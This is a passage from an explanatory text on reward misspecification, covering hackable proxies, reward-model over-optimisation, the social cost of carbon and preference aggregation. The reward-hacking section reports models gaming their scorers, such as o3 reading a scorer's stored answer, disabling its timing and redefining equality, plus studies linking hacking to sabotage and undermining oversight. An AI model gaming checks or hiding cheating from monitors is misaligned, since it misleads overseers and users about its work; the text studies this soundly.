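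The result depends heavily on the last two assumptions. If a law guaranteed hospitals £40 billion, the agent would stop with £60 billion for clean energy and a value of 2,400, still much better than the initial 1,600. If the agent ran out of time when each had £50 billion, it would have reached the best possible result even though its reward was incomplete.

### Why an unhackable proxy is so rare

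*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, then however an agent optimises the proxy, increasing it can never reduce the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot definitely cleans or definitely doesn't clean each room, because it then never ranks a plan above one that the owner prefers.

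This guarantee no longer holds when outcomes are random. Suppose plan P has a 60% chance of cleaning the attic and leaves the other rooms alone, while plan Q has a 50% chance of cleaning the attic and always cleans the kitchen. P has the higher proxy score (0.6 versus 0.5), but Q has the higher true value (1.5 versus 0.6).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

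The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. It can mix the best policy and the worst policy in any proportion. Under each reward, any other policy is as good as some mixture of the two. Suppose that under the proxy, a policy is as good as a mixture with a 30% chance of the best policy, but under the true reward it is as good as one with a 50% chance. A mixture with a 40% chance then beats the policy on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. To avoid this, every policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, which makes the two rankings identical. A harder proof covers agents that can't remember the coin toss. Limiting the agent to policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy doesn't help.

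Under this strict definition, one reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never lead the agent to either policy. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue that result. They also prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, provided that the policies don't all behave identically. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety but doesn't establish how often hacking will happen. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

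### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured how far an agent can optimise a reward model before the true score falls. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and used the gold model to score the resulting answers.

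They tried two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, as in the example with the bug. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's reward kept rising.

To measure the amount of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. If d is its square root, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

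best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·log d)

For best-of-n, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how soon the reward model's errors overtake the gains. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the answers are no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

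Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, but training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

With the reward model fixed, further optimisation eventually lowered the true score, whereas a better reward model raised it. A larger language model began with better answers but gained less from optimisation, and its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. More optimisation helped until the true score peaked, after which the reward model limited further progress.

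Over-optimisation also appears in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

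*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines the effect of data more closely. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, it varied the number of answers to choose from and found the highest gold score. This score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but under either formula each further improvement needs far more data than the last.

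Their theory also suggests that the limit on the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. A lower limit wastes some of the data, and a higher one risks over-optimisation. Both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used a model as the source of truth, so neither study shows where the peak would be for human judgements.

### Reward hacking with automatic checks

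A verifiable reward avoids the errors of a reward model, but the check covers only what its author wrote into it. An early example came from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and didn't finish the race, but it scored 20% more than human players on average. The game counted the points correctly, but OpenAI had wrongly assumed that they measured how well the agent raced.

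Language models that write code can sometimes read or change the code that scores their work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives examples from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a numerical calculation. The program o3 wrote found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled the synchronisation that the scorer relied on to time the program. In another task, o3 redefined equality so that any comparison between its output and the correct answer succeeded.

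o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks. On another, RE-Bench, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%. METR suggests that this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different.

Misunderstanding the task does not explain all of these results. After o3 planned to take the scorer's answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On one task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still hacked the reward in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR thinks the model could probably tell the situation was artificial.

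o3 received no reward for its scores in these evaluations. METR's explanation is that similar tricks had earned reward during training, and that the model carried the behaviour over to similar tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this idea in eight settings. In one, a model records sales but can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, it has to write code that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. Every frontier model they tested exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most of the settings.

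They also compared four pairs of models in which the second had received reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained models exploited the scoring 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the explanation, because training often uses coding problems. But the models without this training struggled to make progress on some of the harder tasks, and a model that can't get far enough to cheat will appear more honest, so part of the increase may come from greater ability.

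Giving models a way to abandon the task, or telling them not to exploit a particular feature of it, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero. METR's instructions to o3 were more general, which may explain why they had so little effect.

Rewarding a model for hacks may also affect its behaviour on other tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite several studies, including one from Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which reinforcing some hacks led models to more harmful behaviour, such as sabotaging code and undermining human oversight.

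*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between passing tests and producing working software. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as a user would need. Every frontier agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, but gaps remained between their visible and hidden scores. The paper treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking. The gap could also include failures that aren't reward hacking, since combining features is harder than building each one. Smaller models had larger gaps, which is consistent with this explanation.

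### When evaluators have the same problem

Evaluators use automatic checks too, so a model that exploits them makes its abilities harder to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to estimate this for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating.

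| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each rule has a weakness. Counting the attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper limit of the interval came out at more than five years of full-time work.

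METR considers none of the three numbers robust. To judge whether the model was far ahead of its rivals, it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

Cheating is easier to count when designers plant a loophole and automatically record whether an agent uses it, because nobody has to judge afterwards whether the agent cheated that way. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this method for text games, and noted earlier findings that agents could get nearly perfect scores on some major benchmarks by hacking alone. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the method to 89 realistic tasks at a computer terminal. The method can't measure how often agents find loopholes that the designers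 didn't know about.

Faulty tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software problems, after its audit found tests that rejected correct solutions. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmarks, cites OpenAI's post explaining the decision. Such tests also do harm in training. If a test expects a wrong answer, as in the coding setting that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, an honest solution earns nothing, and the model can earn the reward only by writing code that the user wouldn't want.

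### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

An imperfect proxy can still be useful. OpenAI acknowledged in its post on the boat race that proxies often work well. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, with some care, people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimising an imperfect reward model improved the true score for some time before making it worse.

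The simplest precaution is to stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence, which many teams use to keep a model close to its starting point, had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. But the reward can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. A team training a chatbot can ask people to rate a sample of its answers every week and stop when the ratings fall. The climate agent's designers would need a similar check on whether the country was better off, but they chose a proxy because they had none.

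Using several measures helps if they have different weaknesses. Suppose a program chooses answers using the lower of two scores, and each scorer has a separate bug that one answer in 1,000 exploits. An answer must now exploit both bugs to win unfairly, and only one in a million does. When the program chooses from 10,000 answers, the average true value of its choice is about 3.8, compared with almost 0 with one scorer. If both scorers have the same bug, the second one adds nothing.

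Reward models that learn from similar data may share many errors. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that combining several models reduces over-optimisation, but according to the title of one of those papers, these combinations "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The hidden tests in SpecBench provide a more independent check, because the agents cannot see them. If a developer trained agents on those tests, the tests would become part of the target, and the developer would need new ones.

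Designers can also repair a proxy after seeing its effects. In the hospital example, the government could add hospitals to the reward once spending on each reached £50 billion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can guarantee improvement even if each reward is incomplete. The guarantee holds only if each new reward covers the attributes that matter most at that point. The agent also must not waste resources or change the world too quickly between updates, or prevent people from changing its reward.

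When a monitor catches a model cheating, a developer could subtract reward, but METR warns that this also encourages cheating that the monitor can't detect. METR suggests using the monitor to find the loophole and then fixing the scoring function. This removes the incentive for that exploit without teaching the model to hide it, although other loopholes may remain.

Repairs work best when mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. A software team can fix a faulty test on the day someone notices it, then retrain the model from an earlier copy. But if the climate agent cut national emissions by moving factories abroad, and the government noticed only after 20 years, the government could add foreign emissions to the reward, but the CO2 from those years would still be in the atmosphere.

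## Who decides what the reward counts

A government that left foreign emissions out of the climate agent's reward by mistake could add them once it noticed, and better data on foreign factories would help it do so. Another government might leave foreign emissions out on purpose because it believes it answers only to its own citizens, and better data would not change its mind.

The first government is uncertain about facts, such as how much a tonne of CO2 warms the planet, and research reduces that uncertainty. The second disagrees with its critics about aims. Two people can accept the same forecasts and still disagree about how much a flood in 2090 should count against cheaper petrol today.

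### The official price of a tonne of CO2

For more than a decade, the US government answered both kinds of question with one number, the social cost of carbon, which is an estimate in dollars of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of CO2. Agencies used it to compare the cost of a proposed rule with the value of the emissions it would prevent. It works like the carbon price in the UK net-zero challenge, but agencies used it to help set real limits on cars and power plants.

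The Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) sets out the four steps the agency uses to calculate the social cost of greenhouse gases. Analysts project population, income and emissions, estimate the warming from an extra tonne of emissions, put a dollar value on the damage in each future year, and discount those values to the present. Agencies began doing this regularly after 2008, when a federal court sent back a fuel-economy rule that had put no value on cutting CO2 emissions. The judges accepted that estimates varied, but wrote that the value was "certainly not zero".

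The table gives the main estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020. The first two are in 2018 dollars and the next two in 2020 dollars.

| Administration | Value per tonne | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | $50 | 3% | Worldwide |
| Trump, first term | $7 | 3% | United States only |
| Biden, 2021 | $51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| Biden, 2023 (EPA) | $190 | 2% | Worldwide |
| Trump, since May 2025 | No official value | None | United States only, unless a law requires more |

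New climate science did not cause the fall from $50 to $7. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, found that officials had used the same economic models for both estimates but had stopped counting damage abroad. They also added a discount rate of 7%. For a 2019 rule on power plants, the estimates ranged from $1 at a 7% rate to $8 at 3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

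The rise to $190 is harder to explain, because EPA changed its projections, its damage estimates and its discount rates together. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) complained that the agency never showed how much each change had contributed. The published figures allow a rough answer. For a tonne emitted in 2030, the 2021 estimate was $89 at a discount rate of 2.5%, and the 2023 estimate at 2.5% was $140. Lowering the rate to 2% raised that to $230. The new modelling therefore added about 57%, and half a percentage point off the discount rate added another 64%. (The split is not clean, because the 2023 rates also decline over time.)

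In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group that had produced the estimates. That May, Jeffrey Clark, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, issued a memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), telling agencies not to put a dollar value on emissions even when courts required them to count the tonnes. He argued that the uncertainties were too great. His list of them begins with whether human emissions are changing the climate and ends with which discount rates to use. Scientists have investigated the first question for decades, but no measurement can completely settle the last, because it depends partly on how much people today ought to care about people in the future.

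A cost-benefit analysis that leaves out climate damage gives the same total as one that values the damage at zero. In June 2025, EPA proposed scrapping carbon limits for power plants without pricing the extra emissions (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). In February 2026, Trump revoked the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases threaten human health, which Tandon, Keating and colleagues describe as the bedrock of federal climate policy (2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*). He said this would save $1.3 trillion, but the official analysis also listed costs ranging from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs*).

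The courts have not yet ruled on the repeal. Lotshaw (2026) reports in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* that in October 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend it while young plaintiffs pursue their challenge. That same week, Virginia's governor put the social cost of carbon at $262 a tonne, according to WVTF's *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (2026). The federal government put no price on those emissions. WVTF also reports that an opponent of the governor's figure called it made up.

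### One programme at three prices

Suppose a programme costs $100 million and prevents a million tonnes of emissions. It passes a cost-benefit test if preventing a tonne is valued at $190, because the benefit is then $190 million, but fails at $51 a tonne, when the benefit is $51 million. The journalist Lisa Friedman puts the value in Trump's first term at less than $5 a tonne, which would make the benefit less than $5 million.

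An agent rewarded for benefits minus costs would run the programme at $190 and reject it at the two lower prices, even with the same forecasts of cost and tonnes. The decision could change within one administration, since the $51 and the $190 both date from Biden's presidency. But people who disagree about the price can still agree on many policies, because a programme costing $300 a tonne fails at all three prices and one costing $3 passes at all of them.

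### How much of the discount rate is a fact?

Economists often calculate the discount rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = ρ + η × g

Here g is the forecast growth rate of consumption per person. η describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. ρ is the rate at which a person's welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. With growth of 1.5% and η equal to 1, someone who sets ρ at zero gets a discount rate of 1.5%, and someone who sets it at 1.5% gets 3%. Damage of $1,000 a century from now then counts as $226 today at the lower rate and $52 at the higher one.

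Officials have tried to avoid this choice by taking the discount rate from markets. The 2003 federal guidance based its 3% rate on the return on government debt and its 7% rate on the return on private capital, and EPA used market interest rates to set its lower rates in 2023. A reasonable argument for using market rates is that our descendants might prefer an investment if it would leave them richer than a cut in emissions would, but this holds only if someone makes the investment and passes it on.

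Market rates also come from trades between people alive now. According to GAO, the guidance itself recognised that future citizens affected by a choice cannot take part in making it. Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that future generations cannot repay a favour, so the usual reason for cooperating with strangers is missing.

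The decision whether to count damage abroad also depends on both facts and aims. Harm in other countries can reach Americans through migration, and American cuts may persuade other governments to make their own. Economists can try to estimate these effects, although the models behind the $7 figure left out many such effects. Someone still has to decide whether harm to foreigners matters in itself. A federal court rejected an approach that left out all damage originating abroad, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University.

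New evidence does change estimates of the social cost of carbon. Eos' *With the Ocean Included, the Social Cost of Carbon Doubles* reports that adding damage to fisheries, corals, mangroves and ports raised one climate-economy model's estimate from $51 to $97 a tonne. That $51 is unrelated to the official $51 figure. Supporters of a 2% discount rate and supporters of a 7% rate could both accept this finding and still disagree about which rate to use.

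Critics with opposite views on climate policy object to how easily estimates of the social cost of carbon can change. The conservative Heritage Foundation (2025) describes the underlying models as highly sensitive to their assumptions. An economist who worked on the Biden estimates and supports strong climate policy goes further in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, arguing that reasonable assumptions can produce "virtually any number".

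The economist cites the European Union and the UK as precedents for doing without such an estimate. In 2009, a year after Parliament made emissions targets law, the UK stopped valuing emissions by the damage they do and began using the cost of meeting its climate targets. The price of a tonne then depends on the cost of preventing the last tonne needed to meet the target. Politicians choose the target, and economists estimate the cost of meeting it, which is a factual question. For the climate agent, this would mean replacing the weight w with a constraint. People can dispute a target as much as a weight, but voters can remove the politicians who set the target. The economist thinks the British method could be hard to adopt in the United States because it has no such law.

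### Why a vote doesn't supply the weights

The social cost of carbon adds up what each person would pay to avoid damage, so people with more money count for more. Voting is an obvious alternative because it counts everyone equally. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the climate agent's original plans: A leaves emissions unchanged, B cuts them by 30%, and C cuts them by 60%.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
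|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | A | B | C |
| Moderates | B | C | A |
| Campaigners | C | A | B |

The campaigners put B last because they fear the expense of a half-finished transition. Shareholders and campaigners prefer A to B, shareholders and moderates prefer B to C, and moderates and campaigners prefer C to A, so each plan loses to another by two groups to one.

No reward function can reproduce these majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. Letting people vote on the weight w wouldn't help, because anyone who cared about the result would vote for the weight that produced the plan they wanted. If officials hold two votes in a row, they can pick the winner by choosing the order. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A.

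Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule has to turn any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking. Arrow's theorem states that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank X against Y, not on where they put other options.
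- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Not every vote ends in a cycle. If the campaigners ranked the plans C, B, A, all three groups would agree that the plans run from weak to strong and would differ only on how strong a plan they want. B would then beat both of the others. Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings, so asking people how strongly they feel avoids it. But then someone has to decide whether one person's "very strongly" equals another's, and people gain by exaggerating.

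### How preference training hides disagreement

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when people disagree for reasons the data doesn't record, standard training ranks the options as a Borda count would. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it. The resulting order is the same as ranking options by the average share of head-to-head comparisons they win.

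Suppose 55% of raters rank the plans A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Plan | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The reward model scores B highest, and many people would call B a fair compromise, although a majority prefers A to B. If the developer had never shown raters plan C, A would have beaten B by 55 to 45. C is nobody's first choice, yet including it changes the winner, which Arrow's second condition rules out. Whoever selects the options for comparison therefore has some control over the result.

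In the three-group cycle, every plan wins half of its comparisons on average, so the reward model would give all three the same score. A designer who saw only the scores might conclude that nobody cared which plan the agent chose.

Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. If most of its users are well off, most will prefer answers that leave out grants for low-income students, and training will make the chatbot mention the grants less. The information is a minor nuisance to the majority, but it could decide whether a poorer student goes to college. The researchers suggest training the model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A developer who sees a wide range knows that raters may disagree, but still has to decide whom to favour.

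Two papers from 2025 examine how serious the problem is. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences*, by Liu, Long and colleagues, shows that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. In its model of random preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. Real preferences are not random, so cycles may be much rarer in practice. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang compared the average satisfaction a trained model provides with the best achievable, and found that the shortfall under standard preference training can be very large in the worst case. Training that looks for a policy no other policy beats in a majority vote has a much better guarantee.

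In the three-group cycle, that alternative would choose each plan a third of the time. That gives a chatbot's users some variety, but a country would draw only once, as with the coin toss between A and C.

### Training an agent to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used votes as the reward. The experiment was a game for four players. Each round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the game. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among them.

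Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the other three each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins. Three simple rules divide it very differently:

| Rule | Richer player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

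The researchers recorded people playing under rules like these and trained simulated players to imitate how they contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the simulated players' votes. New human players then tried the learned rule and a rival rule, and the majority voted to keep the learned one. It resembled the third rule in the table, but gave players very little unless they contributed about half of what they had.

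During training, the reward was a proxy: a prediction of how people would vote. The researchers could check it in an afternoon by asking real people, but the climate agent's designers can't do that for a policy that takes 30 years. Votes are a workable reward where people can experience two policies and then choose, and the team didn't have to define fairness in advance.

In the unequal games, three of the four players started out poorer, so a rule could win every vote by favouring them. Many people would consider that fair, but with three rich players and one poor one, the same training might have found a rule that favoured the rich.

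Future generations can't vote, but voting by the present one may still help them. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues had groups draw on a shared resource that passed to the next group only if the current group had not taken too much. When individuals decided for themselves, a minority took so much that the resource almost always ran out. When each group voted and everyone received the median amount, the resource lasted. Most people were willing to leave something for the next group, and the vote kept the minority from taking more than the median.

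### Weights on social media

Social-media companies choose weights that affect billions of people, usually without asking them. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, a like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 points and a substantial comment 30 points, with adjustments for how close the people were. Before those adjustments, five long, furious comments earned a post 150 points, 50 more than it would get from 100 likes.

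The weights also changed what people wrote. One internal report described a Polish political party whose staff estimated that the share of their posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new ranking. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, call this exogenous feedback, meaning that the system changes the world around it in harmful ways that the reward function doesn't measure. Their example is a news recommender that rewards clicks and so encourages editors to write clickbait. Facebook gradually lowered the weight of the angry reaction and set it to zero in 2020, according to *The Washington Post*.

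*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ranking posts by engagement gives users what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers asked about 800 Twitter users to rate posts that the platform's algorithm had chosen for them and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choices of political posts.

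The researchers then ranked the posts by the users' own ratings. Anger and hostility fell, but the new ranking may also have reinforced echo chambers by showing people fewer posts from the other side. Whether hostility or echo chambers matter more is again a question about aims, and individual users' ratings can't answer it, because an echo chamber also affects people outside it.

### Making the choice accountable

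Thomas Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and others have proposed that developers publish a Reward Report for any system that learns from feedback. As Lambert and colleagues describe it, the report covers the system's context, what it optimises and why, how it may affect different groups, its technical details, and how developers evaluate it and plan to maintain it. It ends with a log of changes, which they consider its most important feature because the system and its surroundings keep changing after release. A report on Facebook's feed would have recorded who gave comments 30 points, what they expected to happen and what evidence would make them reconsider.

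The report would also cover choices that look purely technical. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car told to minimise travel time. The city may have to pay for new signs, special lanes or tolls, depending on whether the car plans for one lane, one junction or a whole route. The proposers' sample reports cover a film recommender, a game-playing system and a hypothetical self-driving car, so they show what a report looks like but not whether it would change a company's decisions.

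The social cost of carbon is a better test, because it already had much of this documentation. EPA listed the kinds of damage it had left out, gave results for three discount rates, took public comments and had outside experts review the work. Such records let auditors identify the assumptions that had lowered the estimate from $50 to $7, but they did not stop a president who wanted to abolish it.

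Documentation may also leave experts with too much control. The discount rate affects the social cost of carbon as much as almost any scientific finding, but few voters will read a technical chapter on it. Experts can also answer a different question from the one the public is asking. Kaufman (2026), in *What economists just don't get about climate change*, argues that economists look for the cheapest way to cut the next tonne of emissions, while most climate advocates want to change the direction of the whole economy.

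When a majority decides, minorities need protection, and that protection can determine the result. In the coin game, one such protection would be a guarantee that nobody gets back less than they put in. The richer player put in 5 coins and would get back 4.4 under equal shares and 2.5 under the third rule. Whoever writes the guarantee therefore rules out both before anyone votes, leaving only the rule that gives the richer player the most.

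People who stand to lose from a measure can also try to change it. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Lowered Cost of Climate Change, GAO Finds* reports that the social cost of carbon became "an industry target" because governments used it to justify strict rules. The Daily Climate's *Key climate cost metric gets the axe*, summarising a ProPublica report, notes that Trump's 2025 order followed the Heritage Foundation's recommendations. Supporters of regulation have an incentive to raise the value, since a programme that costs $100 a tonne passes a cost-benefit test once the official value reaches $101.

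Raters who train a reward model can do something similar by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that preventing this can make the resulting policy worse. If k people with different aims provide the feedback, any method that makes honest reporting each person's best strategy can, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best possible policy.

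Governments could reduce the incentive to lobby over the social cost of carbon by changing it only on a fixed timetable. In 2017 the National Academies of Sciences recommended updating it about every five years. Since then, each of the three new administrations has withdrawn or replaced the official estimates within ten weeks of inauguration. An agent trained since 2016 to maximise benefits over 30 years would already have had the monetary value of climate damage in its reward changed three times for political reasons.

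## Building a reward where no score exists

After a government decides how to treat foreign emissions and which discount rate to use, its engineers still have to turn the decision into a number that an agent can learn from. They can write the rule as code, or have a language model write it. They can show people pairs of outcomes and learn a rule from their choices, or have a model grade the agent's work against written criteria. They can also combine real-world measurements and change the combination when users are unhappy with the results. Each method saves people some work, but all depend on human judgement somewhere.

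### Tuning a reward by hand

Most designers write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does and then adjust the reward values. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

They then tested this in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps moving around a grid that has food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

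The designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The simplest correct choice is 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and every algorithm in the study could learn from it. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people who had researched, used or studied reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Almost all (97%) also rewarded other things, such as not being thirsty. The correct policy was optimal under 83% of the final reward functions when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

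The main cause was that participants rated each situation by how good it seemed in itself. One gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. But an agent adds up its rewards over time. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. A successful trip earns roughly 2.7 on the way there (9 × 0.3), 10 for about ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and −9 for walking back hungry and thirsty, a total of 3.7 in 28 steps. Standing at the water and drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4, so the best policy is never to eat. At some point 83% of participants rated situations in isolation like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

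Participants also fitted their rewards to whichever algorithm they were using, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. Booth and colleagues checked 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had rejected a reward function that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. With DDQN, a later version of DQN, one participant's rejected reward function led to about 138,000 steps without hunger over all of training, while the submitted one led to about 1,000.

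A larger experiment without human participants compared 5,196 reward functions using Q-learning. The researchers ranked them by how well the agent did with a discount factor of 0.99, and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

This makes the bottleneck claim harder to test, because improving the reward while holding the algorithm fixed may produce a large gain with one algorithm and none with another. Hungry Thirsty is only one small world, and an hour is not long. But its goal was simple and known to everyone, and the climate agent's designers can't count on having such a goal.

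### Language models that write reward code

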